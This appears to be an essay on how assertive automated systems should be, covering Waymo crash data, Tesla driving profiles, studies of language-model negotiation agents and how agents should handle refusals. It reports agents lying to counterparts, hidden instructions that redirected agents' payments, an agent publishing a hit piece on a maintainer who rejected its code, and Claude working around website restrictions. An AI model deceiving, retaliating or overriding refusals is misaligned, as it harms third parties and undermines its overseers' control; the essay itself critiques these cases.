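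Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had on the same streets, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury. The company adjusts both figures for where its cars drive, but it adjusts only the 82% figure for crashes that people never report to the police.

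Those totals combine many software versions, from both the polite years and later. Subtracting earlier totals from later ones gives a rough before-and-after comparison. Understanding AI gives the count through June 2025 of crashes serious enough to set off an airbag, and Waymo's pages give the count through December and the latest count. The last row leaves out Atlanta, which Waymo added later.

| Period | Million miles | Airbag crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
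|---|---|---|---|---|
| To June 2025 | 96 | 34 | 159 | 79% |
| July to December 2025 | 75 | 14 | 119 | 88% |
| January to June 2026 | 92 | 30 | 135 | 78% |

Critics of the assertive cars could cite the last two rows, where the rate of airbag crashes rises by about 70%, and defenders could cite the first two. With so few airbag crashes, a difference as large as the one between 14 and 30 would arise by chance about one time in ten. The reduction in injury crashes, which are more numerous, was 82% up to December 2025 and stayed at about 82% in the same four cities over the next six months.

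This is decent evidence that the new style did not cause a disaster, but it can't rule out a moderate increase in harm. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 20% rise in injury crashes, Waymo would need roughly 650 million miles under each style. It would also need a clear date for the change, and its engineers were improving other parts of the software throughout.

The totals also leave out some harms by design. To match police records, the comparison includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. If a Waymo cuts in and the driver behind brakes so hard that a third car hits them, that crash isn't counted. The same rule applies to human drivers, but the totals still miss one of the main ways an over-assertive merge could hurt someone. They also leave out pedestrians who are frightened but not hit. The cars that passed school buses in Austin hit nobody, so none of the 19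 cases there would add to the injury totals.

Companies release software gradually, so a better test would compare cars running the old and new versions in the same city, weather and traffic. Waymo, for instance, sent out its school-bus fix over 12 days. During such a release, the company could measure how often each group of cars makes other drivers brake hard. Hard braking is far more common than injuries, so a few weeks might be enough.

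### Driving styles chosen by the owner

Waymo chooses how its whole fleet drives, while Tesla lets the driver choose. In October 2021, Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, offered three profiles named Chill, Average and Assertive. Tesla said that in Assertive the car would follow other vehicles more closely and change lanes more often, and that it might perform rolling stops, creeping past a stop sign without halting.

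In early 2022, after meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to remove a software feature that allowed rolling stops. The feature let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the feature.

Tesla continued to let drivers choose how aggressively the car drives. It used the name "Mad Max" in 2018 for its boldest lane-changing setting, and in October 2025 it reused the name for a profile with higher speeds and more lane changes than Hurry, the next fastest. NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla about the profile and that the human driver remained responsible for obeying traffic laws.

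There is a case for letting people choose how assertively their car drives. Human drivers already make that choice, within wide limits, and a Tesla owner has to supervise the car and can be fined for what it does. Many people roll through stop signs. Cossette Drossler, a San Franciscan whom Bindley interviewed, does it herself but says "I only do it if it's safe", and she doesn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge that.

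Her distinction seems right. A driver who rolls through a stop sign has at least looked at that junction, whereas an owner who picks the Assertive setting decides in advance for every junction the car will meet for months, including any where a hedge hides a child. The company has also turned a common lapse into a product feature, so every car with that feature fails in the same way.

A more basic objection is that the passenger's choice also puts other people at risk. At 100 km/h, cutting the following distance from two seconds to one shortens the gap from 56 metres to 28. The passenger may arrive slightly sooner, but the driver in front now has a heavy car close behind. Passengers can accept that risk for themselves, but not for the driver in front.

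Passengers can still choose the route, how briskly the car pulls away on a clear road, and whether it changes lanes to save half a minute. The developer should fix the minimum following distance, the smallest gap the car will enter, and the requirement to stop at stop signs, and no driving profile should be able to change these. There should also be a limit on how gently the car can merge, because a passenger who enjoys a very relaxed merge delays everyone queuing behind.

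### Signs of a wrong setting

Blocked lanes are the clearest sign that a self-driving car yields too much. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who sat behind two stationary Waymos for 50 minutes before calling the police. A stop that long is probably due to a fault rather than yielding, but it delays the drivers behind just as much. An operator can look for milder cases by counting how many usable gaps a car lets pass before it merges and how often it waits at a four-way stop after its turn has come.

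Rear-end crashes are a more ambiguous sign. They account for 88 of roughly 183 injury crashes in Waymo's record through June 2026. Waymo's cars have 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would, but only 48% fewer rear-end ones. One likely reason is that a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind while it waits at a light. Another is that a car surprises the driver behind it when it brakes for something a human would drive past. The published totals don't separate these two causes or show which vehicle hit the other. An operator's own records would, and the second cause would appear there as crashes in which its car braked hard with nothing in its path.

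Sudden braking can also hurt the people inside the car. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports that abrupt stops and unpredictable manoeuvres by Waymo and Zoox vehicles injured test drivers, some of whom were off work for months.

When a self-driving car is too assertive, the evidence is mostly in how other people react. The driver behind brakes sharply after a merge, a cyclist swerves, or a pedestrian who has started to cross steps back onto the kerb. The car's sensors record these reactions, so an operator can count, for example, the merges after which the following driver brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared, about the point where braking becomes uncomfortable. Breaking a traffic rule also counts as evidence, even when nobody was near enough to be affected, because people plan their movements on the assumption that others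 will follow the rules.

The two sets of signs can appear together. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found Waymos both disrupting emergency crews and having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. If an operator responds to complaints about blocked roads by making every car bolder, close calls will probably increase. It is better to sort the incidents by who had priority and change the car's behaviour only for the group in which it acted wrongly.

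## How hard a language-model agent should bargain

Two cars settle a merge within seconds by indicating and braking lightly. An agent that bargains in words has time to ask questions, make offers and change its mind, so it can be too hard at one moment and too soft at the next, for example if it opens boldly and then concedes everything.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 278 people wrote prompts for bargaining agents, which then faced each other in 180,098 negotiations. In one task, a seller and a buyer haggled over a used chair. The seller could return it to a furniture store for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one there for $120. The zone of possible agreement was therefore $80 wide.

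### What to find out first

Before it makes an offer, an agent needs to know what its principal will do if the talks fail, because that determines the reservation price. It also needs to know how much a delay would hurt the principal and which terms the principal cares about most.

NegoMate, the agent that won the competition, followed a prompt to write private notes before every negotiation on its goals, the importance of each term, the other side's likely priorities and the price at which to walk away. It earned more points than any other agent in the negotiations with several terms, and ranked second for the other side's satisfaction. So preparation can help the principal without hurting the counterpart, though one agent's win doesn't show how much of its success came from the notes.

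*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with and without software that had them keep track of what each side knew and wanted, and plan every round. When two copies of Grok-3 negotiated a job offer, the software raised their joint-gain score from 0.85 to 0.96, compared with 0.87 for pairs of business students. The strongest models gained little. Some models also got worse at arithmetic, perhaps because they had more notes to keep track of. Claude Sonnet 4.5's arithmetic accuracy fell from 80% to 57% in negotiations over several terms.

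A buyer's agent should also find out what other sellers offer. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft simulation where customers' agents deal with the agents of competing businesses, the customers' agents yielded too easily, and 80% to 100% of them took the first proposal they received. Answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers did worse with almost every model, because their agents still contacted only a few businesses.

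When an agent accepts the first proposal it receives, the customer loses, and so does the restaurant that had a better table but took a minute longer to reply. A simple remedy is to hold the first proposal while collecting two more. The agent shouldn't collect fifty, at least where each reply takes up a person's time.

Knowing the other side's preferences helps an agent only if it uses them to shape its offers. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* reports that agents often worked out these preferences early and accurately, but then failed to build their offers around them. For example, an agent that learns a seller is moving house on Saturday should offer to collect on Friday and ask for a lower price in return.

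### Where to open

A bold opening can help because first offers pull the final terms toward them, and an agent that opens at its limit has no room to make concessions. But an opening far outside the range both sides would accept can end the talks, which matters most to a principal with poor alternatives. A seller whose only alternative is to return the chair for $40 has more to lose from a failed deal than one with a second buyer waiting.

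Human negotiators adjust to differences in bargaining power. *LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four language models, in settings that included six with unequal power, and found that the models made opening offers at the extremes of the range of possible agreement regardless of which side was stronger.

Two sellers in the chair negotiations opened at $150, which was $30 more than the store charged, but only one made a sale. The Art of the Deal, which had instructions to win by "ruthless tactics", mocked each counteroffer, came down only to $140, and lost a buyer who had offered $120. Therapist 2.0, which had instructions to build rapport above all else, asked friendly questions, came down in steps to $126, and sold. They faced different buyers, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the moves after the opening matter at least as much as the opening itself.

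An agent can reasonably open with the most ambitious price for which it can give a true reason. For the seller, that is about $120, because the buyer would have to pay that at the store. This opening leaves the seller room to come down, and the buyer can check the store price.

### How fast to concede

A developer can write the pace of concessions as a curve. If a buyer's agent starts at 60, is willing to reach 90, and plans N offers after the first, offer number n could be

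60 + 30 · (n/N)^k

With k at 1, the offers rise in equal steps and reach 75 halfway through. With k at 3, the agent has reached only 64 by then and makes most of its concessions near the end. With k at 1/3, it has already reached 84 at that point.

Conceding slowly protects the principal's share but delays the deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) simulated supply-chain bargaining in which delay reduced the value of an agreement. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time but took about three rounds, while ideal bargainers would have averaged 1.25. The delay destroyed 21% to 34% of what the two sides could have gained together. Both principals would have done better if both agents had conceded sooner.

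However, an agent that moves sooner on its own may give away its share. Liang and Xu found that how patient an agent was told to be had the strongest influence on who got what, and that instruction may not match how much delay hurts the principal. The size of this effect is surprising, because telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference in *Project Deal*. One possible reason is that an instruction about patience specifies when to hold out, whereas "be tough" leaves that to the model. The best level of patience varied by role and model, so a developer would have to test it for each.

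A refusal doesn't necessarily mean that the agent asked for too much. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in a trading game. The statistical agents gained the most, although others often rejected their aggressive proposals. The language models tended to make cautious offers that others were likely to accept. An agent that can propose again loses little when it is refused, and if nobody ever refuses its offers, it is probably conceding too much.

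Conceding whenever the other side refuses to is risky too. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues found in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* that a rigid strategy called "Tough" exposed systematic weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models. An agent can protect itself by conceding only in return for a concession from the other side. It should still make the first small concession, because two agents that each wait for the other will never agree.

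### What to reveal

An agent usually does best to keep its limit private and share its priorities. The Art of the Deal did the reverse, boasting twice that it could sell the chair back for $40. The buyer could then infer that any price above $40 would beat the seller's alternative.

Sharing priorities is different because it helps the two sides find trades that benefit both. Suppose a two-year lease would leave a landlord 300 better off and the tenant 100 worse off because of lost flexibility. A parking space would leave the tenant 250 better off and the landlord 50 worse off. If they agree to both, the landlord gains 250 overall and the tenant 150. If both hide their priorities, they may settle halfway on each issue and gain half as much.

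Sharing priorities is risky because a landlord who learns how badly a tenant wants the space can charge more for it. An agent can reduce this risk by saying which terms matter most without saying how much they are worth to its principal, and by asking for the same information in return.

Some agents will try to extract more from their counterparts through deception. An entry called Inject+Voss, partly named after the negotiation author Chris Voss, asked opponents to list their next two offers and their "best and final" one. It falsely told them the list "will not be visible to me". One buyer listed $100, $110 and $120, and Inject+Voss sold the chair for $120. With this trick, it ranked second for value claimed but in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction.

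This tactic violates the minimum standard against false statements, however much it earns. An agent on the receiving end should treat everything the other side writes as a claim to weigh, never as an instruction. An agent that fails to do this can lose much more than it would by accepting a bad price. In *Magentic Marketplace*, attackers who hid instructions in their messages got some models to redirect all their payments.

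Bargaining over price alone seems to encourage lying. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23% in negotiations over several terms and 50% in those over price alone. For o4-mini-high, the rates were 6% and 47%. One likely reason is that an agent with only a price to discuss resorts to claims about costs and rival quotes that nobody can check.

Models that lied more than their opponents took slightly more of the gains. The reported effect works out to about one percentage point for a model with a 40% lie rate facing one with a 10% rate. Pan and colleagues found no link between misconduct and payout. A principal therefore gives up little or nothing by insisting on an honest agent.

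### When to walk away

An agent should leave a negotiation when, and only when, the best available deal is worse than its alternative. Agents in the chair negotiations broke this rule in both directions. An agent called The Art of the Deal turned down $120 for a chair it could otherwise sell for only $40. The buyer who negotiated with Therapist 2.0 paid $126 for a chair when the store was selling a similar one for $120, although the seller added a small cushion.

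Agents in the stronger group that Zhu and colleagues tested seldom accepted a deal worse than their alternative. Most models never did, and the weakest on this measure, ERNIE-4.5, avoided such deals in 95% of cases. But the researchers had started with 326 models and dropped those that couldn't reliably walk away when no good deal was possible, so these figures overstate how well language models in general avoid bad deals.

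A harder choice is how much the agent should offer before it leaves. Suppose a buyer's agent may pay up to 100 for a bicycle and has time for one final offer. It thinks the lowest price the seller will accept is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 90.

| Final offer | Chance of a deal | Buyer's expected gain | Seller's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | 16 | 4 |
| 65 | 50% | 17.5 | 6.25 |
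| 70 | 60% | 18 | 9 |
| 75 | 70% | 17.5 | 12.25 |
| 80 | 80% | 16 | 16 |
| 90 | 100% | 10 | 25 |

If only the buyer counts, the best offer is 70. With a weight λ on the seller's gain, the agent chooses the offer *p* that maximises

(100 − p)(p − 40)/50 + λ·(p − 40)²/100

and the answer is (140 − 40λ)/(2 − λ), up to a maximum of 90. With λ at 0.5, that gives 80. Raising the offer from 70 to 80 costs the buyer 2 on average and gains the seller 7, partly because fewer deals fail.

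The principal may not want to pay that 2, and the agent shouldn't spend it without permission. But offers of 65 and 75 are equally good for the buyer, and 75 is nearly twice as good for the seller. An agent unsure of its estimates should therefore lean toward the higher offer, because offering slightly too much costs its principal no more than offering too little by the same amount.

### How agents can be too soft and too extreme

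Language models accept the first proposal in one study and open at the edge of the zone in another, but the two studies looked at different decisions. In the marketplace, an assistant receives a complete proposal, and accepting it finishes the job. In *LLM Rationalis?*, the agent has to name prices itself, and an instruction to get a good deal pushes it toward the end of the range. One agent could easily do both, by opening unreasonably low with the first seller and never contacting a second.

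Both habits may arise because agents pay too little attention to their alternatives. A negotiator's bargaining power depends mostly on the other deals available. An agent that overlooks this will open just as high with no other buyer as with five, and will accept the first proposal even when nineteen other businesses could make a better one. This explanation fits the findings, but neither study tested it. A developer could test it by giving an agent the same negotiation twice, once with a good alternative and once with a poor one, and checking whether its opening offer and walk-away point change.

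If the explanation is correct, telling the agent to be tougher in general would make its opening offers worse and might not reduce its hasty acceptances. The developer would have to correct the opening offers and the acceptances separately.

### What warmth and dominance did

Agents in the main round of the MIT-led competition bargained over the chair and also negotiated a rental contract and a job offer, each with several terms. Each of the 197 agents negotiated with every other agent in both roles. In a preliminary round, they had bargained over a used table. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their prompts.

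The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth and dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing empathy. Dominance meant being firm and pushing for one's own interests, for example by opening high or using a good alternative as leverage. One researcher rated a fifth of the prompts by hand and mostly agreed with GPT-4.5's ratings. A prompt could score high on both traits, as Therapist 2.0 did with 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance.

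Warm agents reached more deals in every task. In the chair task, 68% of negotiations succeeded on average, and a prompt 50 points warmer was associated with a success rate of very roughly 78%. Dominance made no clear difference to the success rate in any task.

The next table shows the other differences associated with a 50-point rise in each trait, first across all negotiations and then only in those that ended in a deal. "None" means no statistically clear difference.

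| | Warmth, all talks | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all talks | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair: own gain | +$3 | None | +$3 | +$4 |
| Job: own points | +112 | −33 | None | +28 |
| Job: both sides' points | +338 | None | None | −7 |
| Rental: own points | +226 | −90 | None | None |
| Rental: both sides' points | +522 | None | None | −17 |

In the rental talks, an agent earned 500 points if it reached no deal and about 2,800 in a typical deal. Warm agents earned more overall because their talks failed less often. When they did reach a deal, they got slightly worse terms than cold agents in the job and rental talks. Dominant agents got somewhat better terms in the chair and job talks.

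The counterpart's satisfaction follows a similar pattern. Across all the chair negotiations, 50 more points of warmth went with a rise of about 0.25 in the satisfaction score, on which agents' averages ranged from 4.15 to 5.34. Among completed deals, the rise was only 0.01. Opponents seem to have been pleased to get a deal, with the agent's warmth adding little. These opponents were also language models, though when the researchers had a model rate transcripts of negotiations that involved people, its scores matched the people's own ratings moderately well.

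These associations may not be causal. People chose how warm to make their prompts, and those who chose warmth may have written better ones. One entry, called Loser, consisted of the instruction "Be the worst negotiator possible." It scored zero for warmth, so its failures make cold agents look worse, even though the instruction is a likelier cause than coldness. The two traits together explain at most 4% of the variation in outcomes between individual negotiations. A better test would take one prompt and change only its warmth.

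GPT-4o-mini also bargained clumsily. In one transcript, a seller called Mr. Nice Guy asked for $100. The buyer pointed out that the store charged $120 and asked for a price closer to that. Mr. Nice Guy dropped to $90 and eventually sold for $80. Stronger models might gain less from warmth because they would fail less often.

### Whether warmth removes the conflict

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away from an agent called The Art of the Deal, so it struggled to claim value despite its demands. This doesn't necessarily mean that kindness works better or that the conflict between the two sides mostly disappears.

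That is true only of deals that would otherwise fail. Nearly a third of the competition's chair negotiations ended without a sale, although every one of them had $80 to share. Rescuing such a deal helps both sides, so if warmth does that, the principal and the third party both have reason to want a warm agent. But once the two sides are going to agree, each extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. In completed chair deals, a 50-point rise in an agent's dominance was associated with $4 more for that agent, and a 50-point rise in its opponent's dominance was associated with $4 less.

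Negotiating over several terms gives both sides more room to gain, but they still have to decide how to divide the gains. Warmth can make that division more lopsided. An agent called Therapist 2.0 asked friendly questions, and its prompt told it to use what it learned "to get every drop of value". Another agent, Mr. Nice Guy, scored 95 for warmth, but its prompt suggested offering to find a seller at least ten student customers and then bidding $0 for the seller's table. Whoever sets an agent's assertiveness should therefore specify its manner separately from the terms it seeks.

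Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and will keep negotiating anyway. The weaker side most needs some consideration in that situation, but the principal may have little to gain from showing it, so a developer can't rely on the principal's self-interest to provide it.

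### What stronger models take

Zhu and colleagues had business students bargain against GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. In a property sale where only the price was open, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gains and the students took 39.7%. The students were always the sellers, so their role may explain some of the gap. They also negotiated a job offer with seven terms, just after receiving special coaching for it, and took 53.8% of the gains, not significantly different from an even split. The students were bargaining for themselves, as many people will when they deal with somebody else's agent.

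Because the two tasks differ, a person bargaining with a capable agent may do better by negotiating other terms too, such as the moving date or the furniture, than by haggling over the price alone.

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, in which agents divided items, bargained over treaties or decided which shared projects to fund. More capable models increased the total gain, but they also took more from weaker opponents. Play shifted from fair to exploitative among models near the frontier. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help it bargain.

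Researchers need a standard of fairness to say that one agent exploits another. A thesis of the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), uses the Nash bargaining solution for two of its three games. This solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If a seller will accept no less than 60 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than 100, the product (p − 60)(100 − p) is largest at a price of 80, which splits the gain evenly. If the buyer's agent is strong and pays only 65, the buyer gains 35 and the seller gains 5. The seller could have done much better with an equally strong agent.

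*LLM Rationalis?*, however, found that better models did not bargain better, though it covered only four models. Liang and Xu found that a model's developer was a more reliable predictor of who gained than the model's capability. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a mid-sized model that beat much larger ones after being trained specifically to bargain. So an agent can't safely judge an opponent's bargaining strength by its general ability. Still, *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) also found that some leading models consistently exploit weaker ones.

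*Project Deal* showed the same gap with real belongings at stake, and the losing side often didn't notice. The buyer's agent that paid $126 knew about the store's $120 chair, but a real buyer might never have learned that the agent had ignored that option. When an agent sees the other side's agent act against its principal's stated interests, it could ask that agent to confirm the price with its principal, though asking would sometimes cost the first agent's principal a few dollars.

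### When the two sides will meet again

Every negotiation in the MIT-led competition was a single encounter. Much real bargaining is between people who will deal with each other again, such as a firm and its supplier or an employee and a manager. Winning a concession today can then harm later dealings by more than the concession is worth.

Suppose a firm's agent buys from one supplier every month and gains 20 each time. Each month there is a 90% chance that the relationship survives to the next. An ongoing relationship is worth 20/(1 − 0.9), or 200. If the agent bargains for an extra 10 this month, the firm benefits only if this reduces the chance of another deal by less than 5 percentage points. The agent has no good way to measure a change that small, so in a valuable relationship it should usually forgo the extra 10.

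Zhu and colleagues found a hint of this trade-off. They scored each model's reputation from its behavior in the negotiations, and most models scored between about 0.55 and 0.65. A score 0.1 higher than the opponent's was associated with a share of the gains about 2.3 percentage points smaller. That is a loss in a single negotiation, but a better reputation might make up for it over a year of monthly orders. This benefit is still a guess, because no model in these games dealt with a partner it remembered from an earlier negotiation.

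An agent that concedes too easily also does worse in repeated dealings. A supplier who learns that the agent always raises its offer after the third refusal will refuse three times. This can happen even when each customer buys only once, because a shop may deal with thousands of copies of the same assistant. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* warns that agents that concede too readily invite exploitation. An agent is safer conceding for a reason, such as a faster delivery or a larger order, than on a schedule that others can learn.

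Usually only the principal knows how much a relationship is worth to them. A person selling a sofa may want the best price from a stranger but prefer to take $20 less from a neighbour. Before it starts bargaining, the agent can ask the principal whether they expect to deal with the other person again and whether they would mind if that person felt they had paid too much.

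## What to do when a person or a website says no

In bargaining, a refusal is often part of the negotiation. A seller who turns down 60 for a bicycle is usually inviting a better offer, and the buyer's agent can make one. But if the seller replies that the bicycle is no longer for sale, the negotiation is over.

An agent that presses somebody who hasn't answered is guessing what they would accept, just as the robot at the door has to guess whether the pedestrian will give way. After a refusal, the third party has decided, and an agent that goes ahead overrides that decision, on top of whatever time or money they lose. So the agent should treat a refusal as it treats priority, and settle it before comparing what each side would lose.

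Overriding refusals also makes asking pointless. People answer an agent's questions because they expect it to respect their answers, and those who learn that it doesn't will stop answering or block it.

### Four steps after a refusal

1. Find out who refused, and whether the matter is theirs to decide.
2. Work out whether the no is final or is a request for more information.
3. Appeal once if there is something to add, honestly and through the channel the other side offers.
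4. Stop, and report to the principal with alternatives.

When someone refuses, the agent can first ask whether it needed their permission. If it did, it should accept the refusal, as when a seller declines to sell. A rival bidder can't order the agent to stop bidding, because the agent doesn't need their permission to bid.

Many refusals are automated, but a login page, a fee or an "access denied" message still reflects the site owner's decision. A message that the server is busy is not a refusal, so the agent can try again later. If the agent can't tell which kind of message it has received, it should treat it as a refusal and ask the owner.

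Someone who replies "Please attach the receipt" is asking for a receipt, not refusing. If a business says "We only accept bookings by phone", an agent that can't make calls can't book, but its principal can still call. Silence is neither a yes nor a no, and it is reasonable for the agent to send one reminder if the person had some reason to reply.

An appeal should add something, such as a fact the other side lacked or an explanation of an error they made. The agent shouldn't invent a deadline, pursue the person through their employer, or come back under another name.

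Limiting the agent to one appeal is usually justified. Suppose a successful appeal would save the principal 60 minutes, and considering it takes the other person 10. If new evidence gives the appeal a one-in-four chance, it saves the principal 15 minutes on average, which justifies taking 10 minutes of the other person's time even when both people's time counts equally (λ = 1). Repeating the same argument might succeed one time in fifty, which would save the principal only 1.2 minutes on average.

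The report to the principal can be short: "The hall doesn't take bookings from agents. I asked for an exception and they declined. You could phone before six, or I can book the one on Mill Road for 40 more." The principal can pick either option but can't authorise the agent to ignore the refusal, because only the hall can give that permission. Sometimes no alternative exists and the task fails, and some companies now instruct their agents to accept this.

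### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Volunteers maintain matplotlib, a free library that programmers use to draw charts. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun asked the project to accept a small speed improvement. According to Willison (2026), Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the request, and the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

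Shambaugh gives two reasons for the refusal in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, to limit the burden on its volunteers, and it had set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and spent longer describing and measuring it than the change would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn from making it.

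Matplotlib's maintainers decide what goes into the library, so they had the right to refuse the agent's contribution. Because the task was reserved for human beginners, their answer to the agent was final. The agent could have made an honest appeal in one comment, asking whether any other task was open to it. After that, it could have told its operator that a person would need to take responsibility for any future contribution, or that the operator could keep the faster version in their own copy of the library.

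Some readers thought that good code should be accepted no matter who wrote it. The maintainers later decided that this improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the machine running it to be worth adding, but the refusal would have stood even if the code had been excellent. The readers' objection is a decent argument for changing the policy, and it belongs in the project's own discussions.

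An agent's operator may criticise a software project in public, sometimes harshly, as other people do. The blog post was different because it attacked one volunteer's reputation. Shambaugh describes it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. A post like that punishes a maintainer for refusing but gives no new reason to accept the code. The post partly worked, since about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. A volunteer who expects the same treatment may accept the next agent's code without proper review to avoid trouble.

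At first nobody knew whether a person had told the agent to retaliate. The answer affects the remedy, though Shambaugh thought it changed little because the agent was willing to retaliate either way. If the operator ordered the attack, the agent needed to be able to refuse, and if the agent came up with the idea, its standing instructions needed fixing. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives each agent a personality file, which the agent can edit. The default text includes "have opinions" and "be resourceful before asking". Shambaugh suggests that lines like these could have led to the attack without any order. That is a guess, but "be resourceful before asking" is poor advice for an agent that someone has just turned down.

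The operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. In a post that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Shambaugh notes that the operator didn't explain why the agent was left running for six days after the attack. Reporting a refusal to the principal does little good if the principal isn't reading the reports, so an agent that has been refused should leave that task alone until the principal replies.

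### What a message costs the people who read it

A message that takes two minutes to read is a trivial burden on one person, but if an agent sends it to 500 people, it uses almost 17 hours of other people's time. A person who spent three minutes writing each of those messages would need 25 hours, so few people would bother. An agent removes that deterrent because it can write them all in a few minutes with little effort from its user, but the recipients still have to spend time reading them.

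Suppose a user wants to rent a rehearsal room, and finding one would save them ten hours of searching. Each owner has a one-in-a-hundred chance of saying yes. If the agent writes to 500 owners at once, the user has a 99% chance of getting a room, but the owners together spend more time reading than the user saves. If the agent instead writes to 20 owners, waits for replies, and writes to 20 more only if everyone refuses, the user has the same chance of getting a room and only has to wait longer. On average, the agent will contact about 110 owners, who together will spend less than four hours reading.

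Software maintainers have run into this problem early. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* describes matplotlib's volunteers facing a "tidal wave" of machine-written code, some pasted in by people and some submitted by agents on their own. Checking code takes much longer than reading a message. At 20 minutes each, 50 contributions would take about 17 hours to check.

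A maintainer benefits from reviewing a beginner's clumsy first attempt because the beginner may still be contributing in five years. Shambaugh considers that effort wasted on an agent. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* raises similar concerns about the actuarial profession, in which volunteers write the magazine and run the exams.

A project's blanket rule against agents will turn away some good work, but the maintainers can't pick out the good work without reading all of it, which they have little time to do. So an agent should respect a general "no agents" rule even when it is confident that its own contribution is good, because every other agent may be just as confident.

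### The shopping agent that Amazon did not want

Matplotlib's maintainers had an undisputed right to refuse, but in Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity, both Amazon and the customer have a claim to decide.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for its user. According to the appeals court's opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the user asks for an item on Amazon's site, the assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, and the servers send back instructions on where to go next.

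Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity then declined to give Comet a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

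Amazon argues that a customer's permission can't replace the store's. In March 2026 a district judge found strong evidence for this and ordered Perplexity to stop. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes the judge's finding that the assistant entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon". Konnath (2026), in *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, reports that Amazon called the tool "a textbook violation" of the law. The objection is also practical, because pages from inside a customer's Amazon account pass through another company's servers.

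The case for Perplexity is that the customer is the one shopping, and the assistant is a tool like the browser it sits in. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals largely accepted this on 4 August 2026. It lifted the ban because Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity, rather than the user, "accesses" Amazon's computers. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. Under that reading, a site owner's objection could turn a customer's choice of software into a computer offence. The court also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

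Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless". On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

Developers shouldn't take the Amazon ruling as permission to ignore site owners. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* reports that the judges limited the ruling to the facts before them and set no general rule for agents. They were also deciding only whether to keep a temporary ban while the lawsuit continued.

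The ruling also leaves open how an agent should behave when the law lets it continue. Customers are entitled to decide what they buy and to get help buying it, and a shop is entitled to know who or what it is dealing with and to set conditions on bots that it doesn't set on people. An agent can respect both by identifying itself. If the shop then blocks it, the agent can tell the user, who can place the order themselves or buy elsewhere.

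Perplexity could answer that identifying the assistant would have given Amazon a veto over its customers' software and left those customers without the assistant for the nine months Perplexity took to win its appeal. That is a real loss, and a shop may have selfish reasons for a block, such as wanting people to browse past its advertisements. But a shop can't enforce its refusal against an agent that hides what it is. Perplexity could have labelled the assistant and fought the block in court, where its arguments turned out to be strong.

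### Claude's workarounds and the false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Most cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude finds that it can't finish a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

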